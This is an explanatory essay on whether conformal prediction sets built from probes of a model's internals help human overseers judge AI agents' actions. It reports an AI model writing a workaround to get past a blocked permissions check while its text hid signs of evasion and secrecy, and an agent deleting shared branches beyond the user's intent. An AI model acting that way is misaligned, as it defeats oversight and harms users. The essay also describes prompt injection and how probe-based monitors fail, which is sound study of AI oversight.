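# Do prediction sets over a model's internal concepts help people judge AI agents?

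## What an overseer sees, and the case for showing sets of concepts

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and looking things up. Each use of an outside function like these is called a tool call. Some tool calls do irreversible damage, so many agent products have a person, the overseer, decide whether to approve, stop, correct or investigate what the agent does. Combining two lines of research could help overseers. Interpretability methods estimate, from a model's internal numbers, what the model is representing or about to do. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a list of candidate answers instead of a single one. Together they could show the overseer a list such as {low risk, medium risk} next to a command awaiting approval.

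Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched a pattern against their names and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Suppose the command has not run yet and an overseer must approve it or stop it.

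She can read the command, which shows what will happen but not whether the user wanted it. She can also read the agent's written reasoning, but it may only persuade her to approve the command rather than explain the choice. For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's prose from its automatic checker's input. The checker did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour when engineers left in the prose and the tool outputs. She can read the outputs of earlier tool calls too, though attackers sometimes plant instructions there (prompt injection). She has also reviewed many requests like this today. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, but such a high rate suggests that many people click without reading.

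The argument for adding a readout of the model's internals is that the text can leave things out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a model's internal numbers into English sentences. In a test for destructive actions during coding, those sentences showed signs 16% of the time that Claude represented the situation as a test, although Claude never said so in its text. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report that accompanies the model, gives an example closer to the overseer's problem. An automatic check blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model then wrote a workaround. Internal signals for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote, but the text mentioned none of them. A readout might also give earlier warning than the text does. In *Goal-Drift Probes*,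 classifiers on the internals of a small household-task agent predicted failure three steps ahead, almost without error.

### From activations to a set

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A concept is a named property someone claims to find in those numbers, such as "high-risk action" or "sycophancy" (telling people what they want to hear). A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a concept from activations. A concept readout is any display of what a probe or a similar method finds.

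Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a probe that suits the overseer's case. It takes a model's activations just before each tool call and divides its probability among three labels. Low risk covers mostly read-only lookups, medium risk covers limited creation or writing, and high risk covers logging in, sending things out and dangerous commands. When a user asked for Tesla's income statement, the probe put 0.997 on low. On the follow-up turn it was much less decided, with 0.438 on low, 0.484 on medium and 0.078 on high. An overseer could see that second result in several forms:

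| Display | What the overseer reads on the follow-up turn |
|---|---|
| One label with a confidence score | medium risk, 48% |
| All the probabilities | low 44%, medium 48%, high 8% |
| A prediction set | {low risk, medium risk} |

Tatsat and Shater report probabilities only. A rule that admits every label with a probability above, say, 0.3 would produce the set in the last row. The same rule gives {low risk} for the income statement, which is a singleton, a set with exactly one label. A longer set therefore signals a less certain probe. The length of a top-k set doesn't signal certainty, because the set always lists the k highest-ranked labels. With k = 2, it would list two labels even for the income statement.

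Conformal prediction replaces the arbitrary 0.3 with a threshold computed from labelled examples, the calibration data, so that the sets contain the true label at a rate the designer chose, called the coverage. At 90% coverage, nine sets in ten contain the true label over a long run of cases, but this guarantees nothing about the particular set on the screen. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found applied papers that wrongly describe the sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Coverage alone is also easy to achieve, since a display that always listed {low, medium, high} would always contain the true label.

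Average coverage can hide errors on the cases an overseer most needs to see. Tatsat and Shater tested their probe on 987 tool calls from an NVIDIA dataset of recorded agent runs. They ran the open model GPT-OSS 20B on what led up to each call and fed its activations to the probe. The probe's top label was right 90.3% of the time, so a display that showed only that label would have had 90% coverage. But most of the calls were low-risk. Among the 69 high-risk calls, the top label was right for 49, or 71%, and the probe labeled 17 of the other 20 low-risk. Class-conditional coverage, which is computed separately for each true label, shows this gap.

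Most research on people and prediction sets concerns sets of a model's possible answers, not sets of concepts. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that involves both. A model takes images of two handwritten digits, which are the concepts, and gives their sum, which is the answer. If the first digit looks like a 1 or a 7 and the second is clearly a 5, the concept set for the first digit is {1, 7} and the answer set is {6, 12}. Good coverage for one set does not guarantee good coverage for the other, because models of this type sometimes learn to give correct sums from wrongly identified digits. For the agent with the branches, an answer set would list possible next actions, such as {delete the local copies, delete the shared copies, ask the user}, while a concept set would list readings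 of its internal state.

Anyone can look at a digit and say what it is, but for a concept such as "sycophancy" or "intends to evade the check", somebody must first decide what counts as the true label. Without true labels, coverage is undefined. Agent research has already combined conformal prediction with probes, but used it to produce the probes' training data. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction to label each step of an agent's run as succeeding or failing, then trained probes on those labels.

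### What "help" means

Claims that a display helps people can mean at least four things, and experiments often measure only one of them.

- **Gain over working alone.** The overseer makes better decisions with the display than without it.
- **Gain over a simpler display.** She makes better decisions with sets than with, for instance, a single warning or a probability.
- **Appropriate reliance.** She follows the display when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong and her own judgement would have been better. Following it in the second situation is overreliance.
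- **Matched confidence.** When she says she is 90% sure, she is right about 90% of the time.

"Better decisions" needs a definition too. Hullman and colleagues argue against using plain accuracy, partly because a sound decision can turn out badly by chance and partly because some errors do more harm than others. They prefer expected loss, which assigns a loss to each combination of action and true state and averages over cases. A display's potential value is then how much seeing it would reduce an ideal decision maker's expected loss, which is the most a real person could gain from it.

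An invented example shows how the four meanings differ. An overseer decides whether to allow each of 100 tool calls, ten of which are harmful. Letting a harmful call through counts as a loss of 50, and stopping a safe one counts as a loss of 1.

| | Alone | With sets | With a one-word warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls stopped (of 10) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Safe calls stopped (of 90) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
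| Correct decisions (of 100) | 88 | 91 | 92 |
| Total loss | 306 | 156 | 106 |
| Her average stated confidence | 88% | 99% | 92% |

The sets halve her loss compared with working alone, but the one-word warning reduces it further, so the sets do not improve on a simpler display. Suppose also that, working alone, she would have stopped two of the three harmful calls she let through, and that she approved them because "high risk" was missing from the set. Those two approvals show overreliance, which the improved total hides. Her confidence, which used to match her accuracy, is now eight points higher. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance throughout, because a person who approved all 100 calls without reading them would be right 90 times, more often than the careful overseer working alone, but would have a loss of 500.

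### The case in five premises

The case for showing overseers sets of concepts depends on five claims.

1. The sets contain the truth as often as the display states.
2. The concept names what the overseer cares about.
3. People decide better with sets.
4. This still holds over long agent runs in which harm is rare.
5. No simpler display does as well.

Most of the evidence on these premises is indirect, because it comes from tests of probes that involved no overseers and from studies of people using prediction sets for other tasks.

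A theorem supports Premise 1, but it assumes that the calibration data resemble later cases, and agents' tasks, tools and surroundings change constantly. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set alarm thresholds on activation probes to produce false alarms in 10% of cases, then tested them on a prompt-injection benchmark in which the agent attempted each task ten times. The false-alarm rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. The study tested alarms rather than prediction sets, and the ten attempts made the test deliberately hard, but prediction sets get their thresholds in much the same way and can fail for the same reason.

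Premise 2 looks more doubtful. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied probes meant to catch agents that are about to obey planted instructions. The usual training method contrasts unsafe runs with all other runs. On Sinha's main model, a probe trained this way perfectly separated runs that contained planted text from clean ones, but it did poorly at predicting whether the agent would act on that text, which is what an overseer wants to know. Its AUROC was 0.672, which is the chance that it scored a random run that turned unsafe above a random attacked run that stayed safe (0.5 is guessing). A display labelled "unsafe action" would really have meant "has read something suspicious". Training on attacked runs alone raised the figure to 0.763 for the same kind of probe and 0.853 for a logistic classifier, so the model's internal states did contain information about whether it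 would act. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, report a starker failure. Their readout distinguished a fine-tuned model from its original without error, but never crossed its threshold on 342 examples in which the model carried on with unsafe behaviour.

Labels can mislead even when the signal is real. In the Mythos Preview episode with the permissions flag, a second readout described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the policy-violation signal tracked the circumvention of a check, not a judgement that circumvention was wrong. An overseer who read "policy violation" as "knows it is doing wrong" would have inferred too much from the label. In the case of the deleted branches, a set over risk levels would not help an overseer decide whether the user had asked for the deletion, because deleting shared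 work is high-risk whoever asks for it. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automatic checker had let through, the checker had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented.

Premise 3 is about people, and theory offers less guidance here than one might expect. A set does not rank its members, so the overseer must choose among them in her own way. Hullman and colleagues collect several habits from earlier studies. Some people form a judgement first, then check whether the set contains it. Others consider only the labels in the set. Clinicians in one interview study described using sets to rule dangerous conditions in or out, which is perhaps the closest match to an overseer's job. These habits lead to different decisions from the same set.

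False alarms accumulate over a run, which matters for premise 4. If a safe step sets off a false alarm with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, a safe run of *n* steps sets off at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Gao calculates that at a 5% rate per step, 40% of safe runs draw an alarm within ten steps and 64% within twenty. When harmful steps are rare, most alarms are false. If one step in a thousand is harmful and a probe catches 90% of harmful steps at the same 5% false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 56 is real. People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

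For premise 5 to hold, a probe has to beat two alternatives, the first of which is a program that reads the text. Sinha's logistic probe scored 0.853, and a simple word-frequency classifier on the visible text scored 0.855. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points when researchers removed the textual evidence of the behaviour. Gao explains this in theory by noting that a fixed model computes its activations from its input. A reader with unlimited skill who had all of that input could therefore predict anything that the activations predict. No overseer can do that, least of all late in a session, so a probe could still save her work, but it has to save more than a simple text classifier would.

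The other alternative to a prediction set is a calibrated probability, one that matches how often the event happens. Hullman and colleagues show that a decision maker who knows nothing beyond what the model knows needs only the probabilities of the possible states. Turning them into a set discards information. In the follow-up turn, the probe gave high risk a probability of 0.078. If that number is calibrated and missing a high-risk call is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is the better choice whenever the probability of high risk exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. At nearly 8%, the overseer should stop the call, but the set she sees is {low risk, medium risk}. A lower threshold for including a label would add "high" to this set, but it would also lengthen many others.

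That argument weakens when the overseer has information the model lacks. She may be the user who asked for the clean-up, and know which branches she meant. A probability that leaves out her knowledge can lead her away from a correct decision, and mathematics alone can't show whether a set would mislead her less.

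## How concept sets are computed and what they guarantee

Split conformal prediction turns a probe's probabilities into a set by measuring how much probability the probe usually gives to the correct label on calibration data. "Split" means these data are separate from the data used to train the probe. If they overlapped, the probe would give the correct labels more probability during calibration than it will on new steps, and the sets would be too small.

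Suppose a team knows the true risk level of each of *n* = 99 tool calls and wants sets that contain the true level 90% of the time. The share of misses it accepts is α = 0.1.

1. Run the probe on each calibration call and compute a score, *s* = 1 − (the probability the probe gave to the true label). Confident correct predictions score near 0 and confident wrong ones near 1.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest score is the threshold. Say it is 0.70.
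3. For a new call, include every label that would score 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the probe gives a new call 0.55 for low, 0.35 for medium and 0.10 for high, the set is {low, medium}. If it gives another call 0.92, 0.02 and 0.06, the set is {low}. A worse probe would have given less probability to the true labels, and its 90th score might have been 0.95. The cutoff would then be 0.05, and with the same probabilities the two calls would get {low, medium, high} and {low, high}.

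The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new call and the 99 calibration calls are exchangeable, meaning the data would be just as probable in any other order, then the new call's score for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label. Calls drawn independently from one unchanging source are exchangeable.

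The guarantee doesn't require a good probe. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, but doesn't by itself make the sets small.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. Any one set of 99 calls fixes the long-run coverage at a number near 90%, which varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 999 calls, the standard deviation falls to about one point. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which concerns systems that decide when to ask a person for help, makes the related point that hitting the target for each new case would in principle take a fresh calibration set every time.

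### Average coverage and rare concepts

Prediction sets can meet a 90% coverage target and still miss the true label on every high-risk step. Suppose 10 of 1,000 steps are high risk. A 90% target allows the sets to omit the true label on 100 steps. Sets that never include "high" but always contain the true label on the other 990 steps omit it on only 10, so their coverage is 99%.

The same thing would happen on real data. Of Tatsat and Shater's 987 test calls, 876 were low-risk and 42 were medium-risk, so a display that showed {low, medium} for every call, without using a probe, would have had 93% coverage.

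*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) explains that this happens because overall coverage is an average of each label's coverage, weighted by how common the label is. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) derives a formula for two labels. The rare label's shortfall below the target equals the common label's surplus above it, multiplied by the ratio of the common label's frequency to the rare label's. In one of the drug-molecule datasets used to test this, the common label was 3.26 times as frequent as the rare one and had 98.1% coverage, 8.1 points above target. The formula predicts a shortfall of about 26 points for the rare label, and the measured shortfall was 25.

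| Dataset (target 90%) | Share with the rare label | Rare-label coverage, one threshold | Rare-label coverage, separate thresholds | Average set size, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23, 1.23 |
| Passage into the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05, 1.26 |
| Stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12, 1.49 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99, 1.75 |

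The pattern also occurs outside chemistry. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that prediction sets for skin images met their overall coverage target but covered harmless moles too often and melanoma too rarely.

The remedy in the table is class-conditional conformal prediction, which runs the same procedure once per label, using only the calibration cases that truly have that label. The threshold for "high" then comes only from high-risk calls, and the guarantee holds for high-risk steps as a group.

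This requires enough examples of the rare label. The procedure uses the score at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where *n* now counts only the cases with that label. If the rank is larger than *n*, no such score exists, and the threshold is usually set to infinity, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Every set then includes the label, whatever the probe's output. A finite threshold therefore requires at least 19 examples at 95% coverage and at least 99 at 99% coverage. If one step in a hundred is high risk, a team must label about 1,900 steps to find 19 high-risk ones. With exactly 19, the 95% threshold is the largest of their scores, so one unusual example determines how often the overseer sees "high".

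The other drawback is longer sets. On the clinical-trial data, the average set grew to 1.75 of two possible labels, so at least three quarters of the sets listed both labels and ruled nothing out. Tatsat and Shater's probe would probably have the same problem. With 69 high-risk calls and a 95% target, the cutoff would be the third-lowest probability of "high" that the probe gave those calls. Since the probe misclassified 17 of the 69 as low-risk, the cutoff is likely to be low, and many harmless calls would have a probability of "high" above it.

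Some methods try to work with fewer examples. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes one that groups labels with similar scores and gives each group a shared threshold. Labels too rare to fit any group still use the threshold computed from all the data, so the original problem remains for them. *Predicted Class Correction* uses the model's parameters to estimate a threshold for labels with no calibration examples. On a large image dataset, it raised the coverage of the worst-covered label by 5.8 points, while none of the other eight methods in the comparison produced a clear gain. This improvement is useful, but coverage is still guaranteed only on average.

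Class-conditional coverage is still an average over all steps with a given label, so sets could cover 95% of high-risk steps yet miss most of those that follow a planted instruction. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each individual input is impossible from finite data without strong assumptions.

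The overseer sees a set and wants to infer the true label, but class-conditional coverage only guarantees how often the sets for each true label contain that label. When high-risk steps are rare, most sets that contain "high" can be false alarms even if the set for nearly every high-risk step contains "high".

### When new steps differ from the calibration data

Agents violate exchangeability in several ways. Each step takes in everything before it, so steps in the same run resemble one another. If the 99 calibration calls came from five long runs and the probe misread one run, about twenty scores would be wrong together. The threshold would then be based on five runs rather than 99 separate cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of four models over runs of up to 50 steps. It found that errors within a run were linked, and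 that averaging over all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

Coverage at each step is a poor guide to coverage of a whole run. With 90% coverage per step, the chance that every set in a twenty-step run contains the true label is only 12% if misses are independent. It could be as high as 90% if the misses all fall in the same few runs. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) builds on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed miss rate among the steps and works under any kind of dependence. For 90% coverage of a twenty-step run, each step may miss only 0.5% of the time, which requires at least 199 calibration examples. The paper finds that errors cluster, which makes the correction stricter than necessary.

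*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* calibrates on whole sequences instead. In the terms used here, each calibration run contributes only the score of its worst step, and the threshold is the 90th smallest of 99 such scores. There is then a 90% chance that every set in a new run contains the true label. The team needs 99 labelled runs instead of 99 labelled calls, and the sets will be longer because the threshold comes from worst steps.

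That handles dependence but not a change in the data. Tatsat and Shater trained their probes on one collection of agent runs and tested them, unadjusted, on another benchmark. Agreement with the risk labels fell from 88–96%, depending on the model and the type of probe, to 44–53%. In one five-step share-trading episode, the probe's top label was "high" at every step, including a look-up of account information, where "high" had a score of 0.837. The benchmark's labels were high for one step, medium for two and low for two. With the 0.30 cutoff from the worked example, only two of the five sets would have contained the benchmark's label. Four of the five would have contained only one label, so an overseer who took short sets as a sign of certainty would have had no warning of the errors.

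A probe's predictions can even reverse on a new dataset. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model's final answer would be harmful, then tested them on a second dataset. The AUROC was between 72% and 88% for five models, but 30.7% and 46.2% for two Gemma 4 models, below the 50% expected from guessing. Further training on the second dataset raised these two figures to 93.3% and 90.7%, so the information was present but the original probes misread it. Readings can also be unstable within a single answer. In the same study, the scores of probes that read only the latest token (a word or piece of a word) changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, enough for a label to repeatedly enter and leave the set.

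Updating the agent's model raises a similar problem, because a probe is trained on one model's activations, and the same activations may mean something else after an update. Tatsat and Shater warn that the features their probes use may drift between versions. New calibration data would restore the coverage, because the guarantee holds even with a poor probe, but the sets might list everything until someone retrained the probe.

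People can break exchangeability too. An overseer who stops suspicious runs changes which later steps occur. Filtering the calibration data can also break it. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) warns that keeping only the calibration cases the model got right invalidates the guarantee. Dropping steps whose risk level the annotators could not agree on would do similar damage, because the guarantee would then apply only to steps with an obvious label, where an overseer needs the least help.

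### Conformal labels for an agent's steps

Kaur and colleagues come closest to building conformal sets of concepts for an agent, although they do not show anyone a set. In one of their examples, a household agent had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It searched the shelves sensibly for a while, then acted as though the roll were in a drawer that did not exist, and failed. They wanted a verdict on each step because a verdict on the whole run would not show where the agent went wrong.

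They first gave each step a reward. From a given step, they let the agent finish the task many times, with random variation in its choices, and averaged the final rewards. If the agent succeeded in four of five continuations, the step would get 0.8. This average over random trials is a Monte Carlo estimate of how well the task is likely to turn out from that step.

They then compared each reward *r* with the rewards of calibration steps already sorted into successful and failing ones, using two p-values:

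- *p*ₛ = (1 + number of successful calibration steps with a reward of *r* or less) / (1 + number of successful calibration steps)
- *p*_f = (1 + number of failing calibration steps with a reward of *r* or more) / (1 + number of failing calibration steps)

A small *p*ₛ means the reward would be unusually low for a successful step, and a small *p*_f means it would be unusually high for a failing one. Comparing each value with a cutoff of 0.1 gives four possible outcomes, each corresponding to a different prediction set.

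| *p*ₛ | *p*_f | Set | Kaur and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | below 0.1 | {success} | success |
| below 0.1 | 0.1 or more | {failure} | failure |
| 0.1 or more | 0.1 or more | {success, failure} | none |
| below 0.1 | below 0.1 | empty | none |

Only one of the two unlabelled outcomes can occur with a given set of calibration data, because *p*ₛ rises with the reward while *p*_f falls. Suppose successful steps rarely get less than 0.4 and failing steps rarely get more than 0.6. A reward of 0.5 passes both tests. If the limits are 0.7 and 0.3 instead, it passes neither. The labelling rule covers only the first two rows of the table, so steps with middling rewards, which may be the most interesting ones for an overseer, seem to drop out before any data reaches the probes.

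Kaur and colleagues prove that the rule labels at most 10% of successful steps as failures and at most 10% of failing steps as successes. The proof is sound under the usual assumptions, but they do not explain how they first sorted the calibration steps into successful and failing, and the bound can only be as meaningful as that sorting. The 10% is also a share of all steps in each group, including those the rule leaves unlabeled. If the rule labels 10 of 100 successful steps wrongly, labels 40 correctly and leaves 50 unlabeled, the bound holds even though a fifth of the labels are wrong.

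Most importantly, the bound applies to labels computed from rewards, which an overseer would not have. Getting those rewards requires letting the agent finish the task many times, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable when the next step might delete someone's files. The overseer could instead use the probes that Kaur and colleagues trained on the labels to predict success or failure from activations alone. The theorem does not bound the probes' errors, which add to any errors in the labels.

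The agent was Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, trained further on expert demonstrations. This training used 60% of the demonstration runs, and the rest were divided equally between calibrating the labels and training the probes. Each step number and each layer of the model had separate probes. The tests took place in two text-based simulators. ScienceWorld has school-science tasks and gives partial credit for sub-goals, while ALFWorld has household tasks and gives a reward only at the end.

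On ScienceWorld tasks like those in training, the probes agreed with the labels 83% to 100% of the time. On unfamiliar tasks, agreement was at least 92% up to the sixth step and mostly between 73% and 80% from the seventh to the ninth. At the tenth step, agreement was 50% for the probe on one layer and 100% for those on the other three reported layers. On ALFWorld, agreement ranged from 60% to 95%. Kaur and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld's single final reward makes the step labels less precise.

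The test samples may have been very small. ScienceWorld had 360 familiar and 165 unfamiliar test tasks, but the familiar-task percentages are consistent with about a dozen steps at each step number, and the difference between 50% and 100% could be one step out of two. Every ALFWorld figure is a multiple of 5%, which fits twenty steps. If the samples were that small, either most steps got no label or the tests used only a fraction of the tasks. The ScienceWorld F1 scores, a second measure of accuracy, also appear to be under the wrong headings, because one is 0.67 where the accuracy is 100%.

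In a preliminary experiment, pushing the agent's activations towards the "success" direction at the third step raised ScienceWorld accuracy by 1.1%. No overseer took part in this work, and the labels concern whether a task will succeed, not whether an action is safe.

### Other conformal methods that read activations

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, built probes that forecast what a model will do before it writes anything. The probes read the activations of the open model Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt and give either a single prediction or none. Ashok and May used held-out data to look for the lowest confidence level above which at least 90% of predictions were right. Below that level, the system makes no prediction and lets the model carry on.

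Ashok and May present this as conformal prediction, but their method controls accuracy when the probe makes a prediction, rather than coverage across all cases. A prediction set with 90% coverage can be empty at most 10% of the time, because an empty set never contains the true label. Ashok and May's probes made a prediction on only 37% of multiple-choice questions on average and deferred on the rest. Their threshold search also leaves no margin for chance, so accuracy can fall below the target. When the probes forecast whether the model would follow a required data format, accuracy was as low as 84% on one dataset, and on another the probes never made a prediction.

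The probes' best result for oversight was in predicting whether the model would comply with a request or refuse it. On a mix of harmful and harmless requests, they answered in 83% of cases and were right more than 90% of the time. An advantage of this concept over many others is that the model's output determines the true label. The probes did poorly when the label depended on facts the model didn't have, such as whether its answer would be correct, and they were less reliable when outputs were long.

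Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, produce sets of answers rather than concepts. They sample many answers to a question and measure, layer by layer, how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about each answer. They average this with how often the answer came up and use the result as the conformal score. On five open models, this score gave a better balance of short sets and few misses than scores based on the output alone, most clearly when the calibration questions came from a different subject than the test questions. A better score shortens the sets and may reduce the loss of coverage after such a change, but they state that reading the internals does not restore the formal guarantee.

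### What the labels measure

All these guarantees are relative to the labels in the calibration data, so the second premise, that the concept matches what the overseer cares about, depends on how somebody assigned those labels. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk levels by keywords in tool names, which put 920 tools in the low tier, 27 in the medium and 21 in the high. A tool for executing commands is high-risk whatever the command, so a command that lists a folder gets the same label as one that erases it. Once the agent has written its call, the overseer can see the tool's name and could look up the label in a table without error. A probe for this label can therefore be useful only before the agent has written the call.

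Labels such as "under attack" or "about to fail" can't be looked up in a table. A probe trained on them may learn something easier that happens to accompany the label in the data. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested for this with a 7-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots of web pages. They pasted a banner with malicious instructions into one step of each recorded browsing session and trained a probe to tell attacked steps from clean ones, which it did with an AUROC of 0.998.

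They then replaced the banner with others of the same size, colour, font and position. The probe also distinguished banners of meaningless scrambled text from clean steps, with an AUROC of 0.998, but its AUROC for malicious banners against scrambled ones was 0.489, about the same as guessing. It was mostly detecting a banner full of text. It may also have picked up some meaning, since it scored malicious banners above harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.718. All these comparisons are rough because there were only 20 test sessions.

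Conformal calibration would not reveal such a mistake. If every attacked step in the calibration data has a banner and no clean step does, sets built on this probe will reach their target coverage. The overseer will then see "attack" on harmless websites that display a cookie notice.

Another substitute is the difficulty of the task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.900 over the twenty runs. Within either task it gets 0.500, because it gives all ten attempts the same score. An overseer watching one attempt therefore can't use the predictor to tell whether that attempt is going wrong.

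The researchers then tested linear probes on two open models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. Early in a run, the probes' average within-task AUROC was close to chance, at 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The activations encoded almost perfectly which code repository the agent was working on, and they also encoded how long the run had become. When the researchers pooled all tasks for one of the models, three simple measures of length predicted failure better than the best probe. For that model, the study could have detected an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, so weak early signals remain possible. Signals from the agents' visible behaviour grew over time, reaching an AUROC of 0.598 after ten turns in another collection of runs, and were stronger for weaker agents. But in replays of recorded runs, stopping early was worthwhile only with a within-task AUROC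 of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

These results cast doubt on the accuracy that Kaur and colleagues report for early steps. Their probes did best at the second step, with 100% on ScienceWorld and 95% on ALFWorld. A step's reward that early mostly reflects how likely the agent is to complete the task, so a probe that detected easy tasks would score well. They didn't compare good and bad attempts at the same task, which would have shown whether the probes detected more than how easy the task was.

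*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that aren't acting as agents. A small model's activations predicted whether its answer would be correct at most about three percentage points better than the question's wording and difficulty category did, and they did worse on one group of questions.

Probes for some concepts pick up more than surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict what kind of capability a user's request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes scored 12 to 23 points higher than a classifier that only counts words on each of three properties, including the request's effect on the world. They also beat classifiers based on sentence meaning. The kind of capability a request calls for is a property of the request, which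 the model already has when the probe makes its prediction. Whether a run will fail also depends on events that haven't happened yet, which may partly explain why probes have so much more trouble predicting failure.

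## Experiments comparing prediction sets with other advice

Two large experiments from 2024 tested the third premise, that people decide better with prediction sets. The sets listed possible answers, such as the objects a photograph might show, and neither experiment involved an AI agent. They still provide some of the most direct evidence on how people respond to a list that grows when a model is less certain, and on whether a simpler display would work as well.

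### Sets against a fixed list of three

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave each of 450 paid volunteers one of three tasks. Some had to name everyday objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds. Others chose the emotion expressed in Reddit comments, and the rest sorted names in Wikipedia sentences into categories such as "politician" or "sports team". Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels and 50 saw a conformal set.

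The researchers wanted both kinds of list to contain the right answer equally often, so they measured how often the top-three lists missed it on calibration data and used that miss rate as the target for the prediction sets. Participants saw the coverage but no scores or ranking. They practised on 20 examples first and learned the right answer after every response, including during the test.

| Task | Possible labels | Model's top answer right | Average set length | Sets over top three | Sets over no help | Top three over no help |
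|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The last three columns give Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On the emotions task, the *d* of 0.4 corresponds to 59.1% accuracy with sets and 55.4% with top-three lists. The advantage of sets over top-three lists was statistically significant on all three tasks. Better coverage does not explain it, since on the emotions test data the sets contained the right answer slightly less often than the top-three lists (91.8% against 94.4%).

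Prediction sets did not reliably save time. People were clearly faster with them on the names task (*d* = 0.9 against either alternative). On the objects task the differences could have been due to chance, and on the emotions task people with no help had the lowest average time. Reading a list takes effort, which can cancel out the time people save by considering fewer labels.

The sets helped most when they were singletons, meaning they contained only one label. To see whether length mattered, Cresswell and colleagues rebuilt the emotions sets with less efficient settings, which raised the average length from 2.49 to 2.77 labels at the same coverage target, and showed them to 50 new people. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% for the shorter sets. That difference is about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. At any given length, people were about equally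 accurate with either version, but the version with longer sets on average had fewer singletons.

Another follow-up replaced the model in the objects task with a weaker one, whose top answer was right 61.1% of the time. People were more accurate with the stronger model, and the gain was much larger when they saw sets than when they saw top-three lists. This was because the stronger model's sets more often contained just one label, while a top-three list always contains three. A weak probe's long sets would therefore probably not help an overseer much, even if they reached their coverage target.

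People chose an answer from the set 95% of the time on objects, where they were told the coverage was 94%, and 92% of the time on emotions, where they were told it was 92%. With top-three lists, the rates were slightly higher, at 97% and 94%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying length of the sets may help people see when to trust them. But a match between these rates and the stated coverage is weak evidence that people rely on the sets appropriately. If the sets miss the right answer on 8 of 100 comments, and someone goes outside the set on 8 other comments, she matches the stated coverage but makes at least 16 errors.

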